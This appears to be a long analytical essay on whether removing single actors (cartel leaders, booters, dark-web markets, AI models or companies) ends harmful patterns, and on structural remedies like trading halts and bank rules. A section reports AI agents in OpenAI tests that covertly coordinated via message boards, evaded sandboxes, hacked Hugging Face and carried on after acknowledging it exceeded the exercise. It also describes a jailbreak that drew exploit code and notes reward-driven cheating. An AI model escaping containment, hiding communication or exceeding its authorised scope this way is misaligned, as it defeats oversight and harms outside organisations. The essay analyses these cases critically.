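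In an independent study, *Kingpin approaches to fighting crime and community violence*, Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018) reached a similar conclusion. They mapped where each cartel operated and compared municipalities as leaders were captured at different times. Homicides showed a large and lasting increase where a leader was captured, and there were also effects in other places where the same cartel was present. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the work, also titled *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, the increase came mainly from killings of working-age men, while domestic violence and infant mortality did not change. Those measures would probably have worsened too if the captures had only coincided with a general decline in living conditions.

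Researchers still disagree about when violence rises after a leader is removed. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* argues that removing leaders should first weaken a criminal group and reduce violence, which then returns as the group splits and new groups emerge. Calderón and colleagues, however, found an increase within the first six months. Both accounts attribute the increase to the contest to replace the leader.

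We can't tell from a rise in homicides how much of the drug trade other people took over. Killings may have risen because someone replaced the leader within days and fought to keep the position, or because the position stayed empty while rivals killed one another. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* argues that the trade continued as well. Even if trafficking did fall for a while, residents suffered more deaths, which the simple model of lost activity leaves out.

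### Removals with longer effects

Some removals had effects that lasted for months. The best evidence concerns booters, websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to knock other websites or online gamers offline by flooding them with traffic. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured attacks over five years with a network of decoy servers. These imitated the vulnerable machines that booters use to amplify their traffic, so they recorded attacks as they happened. The paper then tested whether the number of attacks fell after each police action, allowing for trends and seasons.

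Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader actions were more effective. The table also includes a later operation, which *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines using data from the attacked networks, the booters and the sites police had seized.

| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
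| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closed the section where booters advertised, October 2016 | Fewer attacks worldwide | 13 weeks, longer in some countries |
| British police bought search adverts warning that booters are illegal, from December 2017 | British attacks stopped growing while American ones kept rising | About as long as the campaign, roughly six months |
| The FBI closed booters and brought charges, December 2018 | Down by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
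| Police in several countries seized booter sites, December 2022 | Down by 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| Police seized more sites, May 2023 | Little or none | – |

HackForums closed the section itself, without being prosecuted, soon after a series of huge attacks had brought unwelcome attention to hackers' forums. Sellers lost the place where many of their customers found them, so one booter could not simply take over another's business.

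Booters also depended on people who were harder to replace than a website. *Booting the booters*, a set of slides by Collier, Thomas and colleagues about the research, recommends targeting the people who run the servers. The work requires some technical skill but is tedious and low in status, so few people who can do it want to. If a prosecution persuades one of them to quit, finding a replacement may therefore take longer than replacing a seized web address.

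The police operations of 2022 and 2023 did lasting damage to the booters (DDoS-for-hire services) they targeted, but not to the market as a whole. Police seized around 60 web addresses in total, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025). More than half of the booters that lost their sites in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those in the second wave were back in about two days. The new sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but the total number of attacks recovered within six weeks.

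American action against the suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients had a larger effect. In 1995, the government shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make the drug. *The War on Drugs* (2009), by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions dropped by half. The price returned to normal within four months, but purity and hospital admissions took about 18 months to approach their earlier levels.

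When police closed drug markets in Operation Onymous, buyers found other sellers at the same price. Prices did rise when laboratories lost their chemicals, because the laboratories could not easily find another source, and the effect lasted until traffickers developed new ones. A regulator could use price as a sign in other markets too, because a price that stays level after a participant leaves suggests that others can readily replace it.

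Language can also slow replacement. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that users of closed markets rarely moved to the large Russian ones, probably because of language and distance. In April 2022, German police seized the servers of Hydra, a Russian-language market that dominated dark-web trade. Chainalysis, a company that traces digital currency, estimated that revenue across all dark-web markets fell from about $3.1 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2022. Several Russian-language successors competed for Hydra's customers, and revenue partly recovered the following year, much more slowly than in the nine-day recovery described earlier. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since 2022 was a bad year for digital currencies.

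### Hubs and ordinary members

Many others depended on HackForums, the chemical suppliers and Hydra. Network theory explains why removing such a participant can have a disproportionate effect. If 99 of 100 companies trade only through the remaining one, removing a company at random will almost certainly affect that company alone, but removing the hub cuts off everyone.

The physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, worked out the consequences for less extreme networks in 2000. They compared networks where everybody has roughly the same number of links with scale-free networks, where a few nodes have a great many. In a scale-free network, the probability that a node has k links follows approximately

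P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

If γ is 2.5, nodes with 100 links are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 10, but a large network will still contain some. A random failure usually hits one of the many nodes with few links, so it does little damage. When the researchers removed 5% of the nodes at random, the average number of steps between the remaining nodes hardly changed, but it doubled when they removed the 5% with the most links. In the networks where all nodes had a similar number of links, it made little difference which ones they removed.

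Maps of real networks behaved similarly. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports that a map of the internet broke into fragments after losing about 3% of its nodes, when the best-connected were removed first. A sample of 325,729 web pages did the same after losing 6.7% of its pages this way. Food webs, which record which species eat which, broke up after losing about 20% of their species when the best-connected were removed first, and about 95% when species were removed at random.

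These calculations assume that nobody repairs the network after a node is removed, but the customers of a closed market look for another one. AlphaBay was a hub with over a million buyers, and its closure cut them all off at once. Many had found a new market within days. Investigators can therefore use hub status to estimate the initial disruption, but how long it lasts depends on how easily the hub can be replaced.

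Removing a participant is most likely to work when many others depend on it and nobody can quickly copy it. The owner of a marketplace usually meets only the first condition, since other people can rent servers and install similar software. The methamphetamine suppliers met both conditions for more than a year. In Critch's production web, a company that made an essential component for the whole web might resemble those suppliers, but a construction company that rivals can imitate would resemble an ordinary dealer.

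Removing a hub from a lawful economy can also harm bystanders. Customers of a large payment company depend on it every day, whereas nobody outside Silk Road needed it to stay open. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, lenders pulled back from other firms too. A network can therefore fail to replace a hub because the removal frightened other participants, which does not mean the authorities succeeded.

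### How far the comparison carries

In these cases, people still wanted drugs or free films after a removal, so whoever took over had customers waiting. In a structural loss of control, demand for automation would likewise persist as long as companies gained by automating more than their rivals. If that demand went away, for example because customers came to prefer companies with human managers, the effect of a removal might last much longer.

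Lawful businesses could replace one another faster than criminals do, because they can openly advertise, borrow money and hire a bankrupt rival's staff. But some lawful work requires factories, licences or years of training, while a booter or a pirate site needs little more than rented servers. Researchers would have to measure how easily one supplier can replace another in each industry separately, and do the same for AI models.

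Punishment is also likely to frighten lawful companies less when the conduct that leads to a loss of control is legal. After Operation Onymous, dealers on untouched markets had reason to fear arrest because they were committing the same crime, and their fear lasted nine weeks. If a court punished one automated company for fraud, its honest rivals could take over its customers and keep reducing human oversight without risking the same charge, so they might not be frightened at all.

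The police also chose many of these targets because they were large or notorious, so removing a participant at random would probably have a smaller average effect than these studies found. But most of the researchers followed events for weeks or months, so they could have missed slower effects of repeated pressure. Vu and colleagues found signs of such effects in chats among booter operators and customers, who had come to see the business as less safe. They also found that some operators had left it.

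## What happens when one AI model is shut down or one AI company is sanctioned?

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. Users in Italy lost access for about four weeks. Because people in neighbouring countries kept access, the block created a natural experiment in how easily people can do without one AI product.

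### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Two economists studied the effect on programmers who use GitHub, a site that stores code and records the time of every change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, before and after the ban. In simplified form, they estimated

Y(i, t) = β D(i, t) + α(i) + λ(t) + ε(i, t)

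Here Y is 1 if programmer i published a new version of some software on day t, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for Italians once the ban had begun, and β is the ban's effect. α allows for lasting differences between programmers, λ allows for days when everyone works more or less than usual, and ε is what remains unexplained.

On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a new version. In the first two working days of the ban, the figure for Italians was about 1.2 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted, a drop of around half. The researchers found no significant effect over the next three working days. Italians also searched more for tools that hide a user's location, and the researchers suspected that programmers had lost time looking for a way round the ban.

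The drop appeared in only one of four measures of activity, and programmers without an organisation showed no effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version that replaced the first, followed more than 36,000 users and used broader measures of output. It found that the ban did not systematically change the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers. This effect then shrank.

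Italian programmers apparently managed well during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which suggests that it was easy to replace. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was still available, and guides to evading the ban soon appeared online. But this is weak evidence about tools that people rely on. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the ban was short and that some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT, which was only four months old. A company that lets AI agents order its supplies and answer its customers would have far more to rebuild if those agents were shut down.

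### OpenAI's agents rebuild their message board

Governments and companies are more likely to shut down a model after it has done harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents very difficult hacking exercises and meant each to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what software can reach. But the agents found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

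| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff on call decided the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brought down the shared system, and security staff began to investigate |
| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the system, which erased the message board, but agents had already set up a new one |
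| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed the agents' activity, stopped the tests and disclosed its part in the intrusion |

The people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board, and security staff erased it only as a side effect of other repairs. So the board's return shows little about how well a deliberate attempt to stop the messages would have worked. But the staff had also removed passwords and closed one route that the agents had used, and the agents found others. The agents still had as much to gain from sharing discoveries as before.

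Individual agents were replaceable too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents objected to parts of the attack on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* recounts that the agent that created one message board passed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. One agent gave much the same excuse as the banker who bought bad mortgages despite his misgivings. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that hacking an outside company went beyond the exercise, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

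After the intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, an internal research model, by locking away its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had repeated part of the attack and copied some private data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

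So the quarantine did not end the problem. OpenAI had also tightened its sandboxes, restricted internet access and spent more on monitoring. It says it contained the September incident, whereas the agents in July had been active for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing. These broader safeguards may have worked better than the quarantine, but two incidents are not enough to tell.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from their sandboxes, and the agents succeeded, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found further weaknesses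 in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The exercises contributed to the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents may have worked longest on the hardest exercises, but OpenAI thinks the lack of an acceptable way to give up drove them to riskier methods. It also found that training had rewarded an earlier model for probing its surroundings in search of answers. A new model given similar training and the same exercises might well do the same.

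One company owned the model, chose the exercises and could switch everything off, which it did once it understood what was happening, so none of this was a structural loss of control. The agents' behaviour is evidence only about the narrower idea that removing the model that did the damage is enough to stop similar damage.

### Do shared practices explain the incidents?

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April. Those intrusions began before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, so the models were not copying that attack. A defect in any single model is also an unlikely explanation, because several models at two companies were involved.

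Practices shared by AI developers are a better explanation than the faults of one model or company. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks but can also reward it for cheating if the cheating goes unnoticed. They also test models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, to learn what a malicious user could do with them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the July attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If OpenAI is right, other companies that train and test models this way should expect similar trouble.

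However, models from several companies may have become good enough at hacking at about the same time. After July, companies also had a strong reason to search old records, so incidents that would once have gone unnoticed came to light together. OpenAI's search led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Researchers could separate these explanations by running models from different companies on the same exercises, with and without permission to give up. If the permission greatly reduced break-ins by every model, the design of the tests would matter more than the choice of model.

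### Three weeks without Claude Fable 5

The US government forced a model offline in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the country, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to find certain software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

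Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It also objected that the order would achieve little. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws and written similar code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is correct, anyone who wanted to use the jailbreak for an attack could have switched to another model the same day.

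The suspension led to a repair. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a filter that detects the jailbreak and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the filter stopped the jailbreak in more than 99% of its tests. Mythos 5 returned only for a limited number of vetted American organisations. But the order applied only to Anthropic, so it did not require the makers of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 to add a similar filter.

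The government also put pressure on at least one competitor. OpenAI said it was complying with a similar request when it first offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI added that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Critics complained that the suspension had given Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. Three weeks is not much time to train a model, so this complaint makes more sense as a worry about losing customers. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, which probably made it easier for many of those customers to wait.

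In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Wall Street Journal reported on the 28th. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Two days after the report, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. OpenAI's decision kept one unreliable model from the public with little disruption to customers, but it could not slow the adoption of AI much because people already had something nearly as good.

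### The Pentagon replaces Anthropic

A sanction on a whole company goes further than a ban on one model. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

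OpenAI announced an agreement with the department later the same day, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026) reported that the weapons maker Lockheed Martin told reporters it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models.

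Signing a contract is quicker than replacing software that people already use. Trump allowed agencies six months to stop using Claude, and the military used it in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work. Replacing Claude therefore took between a few weeks and almost nine months. The replacement may still be incomplete, since 17 former national security officials noted in a court filing that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

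The courts have partly upheld the sanction. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once to put contractors at risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ.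 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic remained part of the wider economy despite the sanction. When it listed its shares on 19 November, investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion, and the shares closed that day 17% above the offer price. Its Pentagon contract had been worth $200 million, so even losing all its defence work would have been a small setback.

The more important effect may be on other companies. Anthropic lost the government's business because it insisted on limits, including one that would have kept people involved in decisions about weapons. The former officials warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could bring the same label. The same kind of pressure drives the production web, though here it comes from a customer rather than competitors. The Pentagon would answer that an elected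 government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces use lawful tools, and that this is also a form of human control. That is a serious argument for choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why the government also had to stop contractors from using Claude.

### What chip controls have delayed

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese companies have still obtained powerful chips. The American chip designer Nvidia soon offered China the H800, a slower chip that stayed just within the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023, but smugglers supplied other chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand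 into China in 2024. American policy has also changed more than once, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

China has found chipmaking equipment much harder to replace. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used older machines to make a fairly advanced chip for a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after its Taiwanese competitor TSMC began mass-producing comparable chips. In June 2025, an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of what Nvidia sold.

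SMIC was already behind before the controls, so they explain only part of its five-year lag. Still, ASML's machines resemble the ingredients that methamphetamine laboratories lost in 1995, because many buyers depend on them and no other supplier can quickly replace them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans held his company back more than any lack of money.

China's delay of years in chips has led to a much shorter delay in its AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese engineers found ways to train models with less computing power, and they could rent chips abroad. There is little sign that the controls have made Chinese companies less eager to automate. They still compete with one another and can use the models they have.

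### How long would a replacement model take?

If a government shut down one company's best model, the closest competing models could take over most of its work at once. If the government shut down all of those too, people would turn to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can run because their developers publish the weights. A developer cannot withdraw a model after thousands of people have copied it.

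Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its estimate of the lag for Chinese models is more cautious, and is relevant because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The table shows the effect of each lag if a shutdown removed 25% of all AI activity. It assumes that nobody could take over any of that activity until an equally good open-weight model appeared, and that users would then switch immediately.

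| Time until replacement | Average loss over one year | Average loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 1% |
| 7 months | 15% | 3% |

These estimates are too high in that most users would accept a slightly worse model before an equal one appeared, and too low in that companies need time to install and test new software, as the Pentagon did. The lag may also have changed since late 2025, and a model can match another on standard tests but do worse at real work. Even so, the estimates suggest that a shutdown could cause a delay of some months, which might be valuable if somebody used the time to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

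Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Someone with harmful aims could make the same switch. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be as capable as the model it quarantined.

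### Could fewer competitors reduce the risk?

Removing one model or company could help even if others take over its activity, because the remaining companies might hurry less. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety.

Each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

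Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Victory would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, once it allows for the chance of disaster. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

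(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader will choose the highest safety that satisfies this condition, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. Safety rises with the lead and falls with enmity.

The leading team's advantage is usually smaller when more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With e at 1, the average probability of disaster is then n/(n + 1), which is 83% for five teams, 80% for four and 67% for two. These percentages depend on arbitrary assumptions and are not predictions about real AI, but they show how a race can become safer when a competitor leaves.

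It matters a great deal which competitor leaves. The paper does not discuss sanctions, but its rule for the leader's safety implies the following for a race that starts with five teams and a disaster probability of 83%:

| Team removed | Average probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| The leader | 83% |
| The runner-up | 67% |
| Any other team | 83% |

If the runner-up in an AI race is shut down, the leader's average lead doubles, and it can be more careful. If the leader is shut down instead, the runner-up takes its place with another team just as close behind. Governments are most likely to notice and punish the company with the most advanced model, so a response focused on finding a culprit may remove the company whose removal does least to ease the competitive pressure.

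Sanctions could also increase enmity. If chip controls extended one country's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would drop slightly, from 0.40 to 0.375, even though its lead had grown by half. Nobody has measured enmity in this sense, so we can't tell from the model whether the actual controls have made AI development safer. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that discovers a close competitor has a reason to hurry.

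*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a newer model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk of catastrophe from the resulting AI goes up. If the model is right, a sanction that removed one company from the race might reduce the danger even if competitors hired all its staff and bought all its chips, because fewer companies would be dividing the same resources.

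Both models describe a race with a winner. A structural loss of control may have no such end point, since companies can keep handing decisions to software for as long as that is profitable. Two large companies could compete over this as fiercely as five small ones. A sanction also reduces the number of competitors only if no new company replaces the one it removed, and the profits that attracted the removed company would still be there.

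## Which remedies change the system, and have they worked?

A rule that binds every company leaves no gap for a competitor to fill, which is its main advantage over removing a single company. But activity can move to companies or countries the rule doesn't cover, much as drug buyers moved to markets that police had left open. So we should judge a structural response the same way we judge a prosecution or a shutdown, by whether the harmful pattern returns and what other damage the response causes. Most of the evidence comes from finance, because regulators rewrote their rules after 2008 and 2010 and later shocks tested the new ones.

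### Price bands for every share

Five weeks after the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The pause came only after some people had already traded at extreme prices. The limit up-limit down rule, which began to replace these pauses in April 2013, blocks such trades in advance. It works as follows, according to NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*:

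1. A central data processor averages the prices of a share's trades over the last five minutes. This average becomes the reference price, which changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and at most every 30 seconds.
2. The processor sets a price band around the reference price. For most large companies' shares the band is 5% either way, and for most smaller ones it is 10%.
3. Exchanges and other trading venues must prevent trades outside the band.
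4. If the lowest offer falls to the bottom of the band and finds no buyer, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. The same applies in reverse at the top of the band.
5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it for five minutes.

If the rule had applied during the flash crash, a 5% band around Accenture's price of $39.98 would have prevented any sale below $37.98. The price could have dropped further, but only in steps, as the average fell or after a pause.

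Exchanges used to cancel trades at absurd prices afterwards. Cases where they cancelled six or more trades in one share on the same day fell from about 36 a month under the earlier pauses to about 13 under the new rule, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Eighteenth Amendment* (2018). These figures come from the exchanges, which wrote the rule. The SEC's economists also found that sudden price reversals had become smaller, although some of their results depended on the method.

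### The morning of 24 August 2015

The rule's first severe test came on a Monday, after share prices had plunged in Asia. American exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. The halts affected 471 securities, 257 of them more than once, and one fund was halted 11 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

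A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, profit from any gap. If the fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. On 24 August, they often could not do this because trading in the fund or in some of those shares had stopped. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that many market makers told researchers they had wanted to buy more during the fall but were held back by, among other things, the halts and the fear that exchanges would later cancel their trades.

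The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) published that study and had a reputation to protect, since it had been slow to open that morning. By 9:35, five minutes after the official start, it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. However, the slow opening cannot explain everything, because a large fund that held only Nasdaq shares, all of which opened on time, also traded far below the value of its holdings.

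The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) gives trading data for three funds that track the S&P 500. For two of them, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. Trading in the third fund halted twice, and between the halts its gap was more than 250 times the usual size. The three funds hold practically the same shares, so their holdings cannot explain the difference. But the data do not show whether the halts drove market makers away or a shortage of market makers caused the halts.

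The rule also slowed the recovery. About 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, as Nadig (2015) noted in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*. A separate rule, which stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, did not take effect that morning. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2% because it still used Friday's prices for shares that had not opened, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary of the SEC's findings.

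The investment funds' trade body argued in ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* that halting trading had worked but that the exchanges had no common way to restart it. They later changed this and two other parts of the rule:

| In August 2015 | Afterwards | Date |
|---|---|---|
| If a share had no opening trade, its first band could be based on unrealistic opening quotes | The band starts from the previous day's closing price | July 2016 |
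| Other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange could not | The listing exchange must reopen first, within price limits that widen if too few buyers or sellers appear | November 2017 |
| Bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day | The bands keep their normal width | Approved April 2019 |

Halts fell from an average of 64 a day in the first half of 2016 to nine a day over the next two years. Markets were also unusually calm in 2017, so the new rules were probably not the only cause. The exchanges said in 2018 that nothing like 24 August had happened since.

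In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide rule halted all American share trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 closed below its level at the halt. A pause gives people time to find buyers and check their systems, but it does not remove their reasons for selling. A working group from the exchanges and trading firms later reported that the halts had worked as intended and that investors had not rushed to sell before them.

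China had a worse experience with a similar rule. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the second time it closed within half an hour of opening. Investors seem to have sold quickly because they feared being unable to sell later. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

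### Safer banks and the risks outside them

After 2008, regulators tried to make banks better able to survive losses and sudden withdrawals. Basel III, an international agreement published in 2010, raised the amount of common equity (shareholders' money) that banks must have. Previously, 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets could be enough. (Risk weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value.) The new minimum is 4.5%, plus a 2.5% buffer that a bank can use only if it limits dividends and bonuses. The largest banks need more than this combined 7%.

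A second rule addresses the kind of panic that brought down Lehman Brothers:

liquid assets / net withdrawals expected in a 30-day panic ≥ 1

Under liquidity rules, if a bank could lose $40 billion in cash during a month of financial stress, it must hold at least that much in cash, government bonds or other assets it can easily sell. The rules apply to careful and reckless lenders alike, so regulators do not have to work out who will cause the next crisis.

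In a 2022 review, the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that wrote the standards, found that banks had become more resilient. Large international banks had raised their common equity from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13%. The committee was judging its own work, and some outside evidence is less favourable. In 2016, the economists Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found that share and option prices did not suggest that large banks were much safer than before the crisis. They thought weaker profit prospects had offset some of the benefit of the extra capital.

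No large bank failed in March 2020, but governments and central banks were supporting the whole economy, so this is not clear evidence that the remedies worked. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank collapsed. American regulators had exempted banks of its kind from the liquidity rule. The Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank would have failed an earlier, stricter version of the rule.

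Stricter rules for banks can also shift business to non-banks. Suppose that banks make 60% of risky loans, a rule makes them halve this lending, and non-banks take over 70% of what the banks give up. Total risky lending then falls by only 9%. In the United States, the share of new mortgages from non-bank lenders nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and in a 2018 paper Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of this growth to heavier regulation of banks. However, non-banks replaced only part of the lending that banks gave up.

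By 2019, non-banks held almost half of the world's financial assets, up from 42% in 2008. In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in one type of American money market fund within two weeks. Hedge funds and other investors sold government bonds so quickly that even the market for them, normally the easiest in the world to trade in, stopped working properly. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds within weeks and lent against the money market funds' assets.

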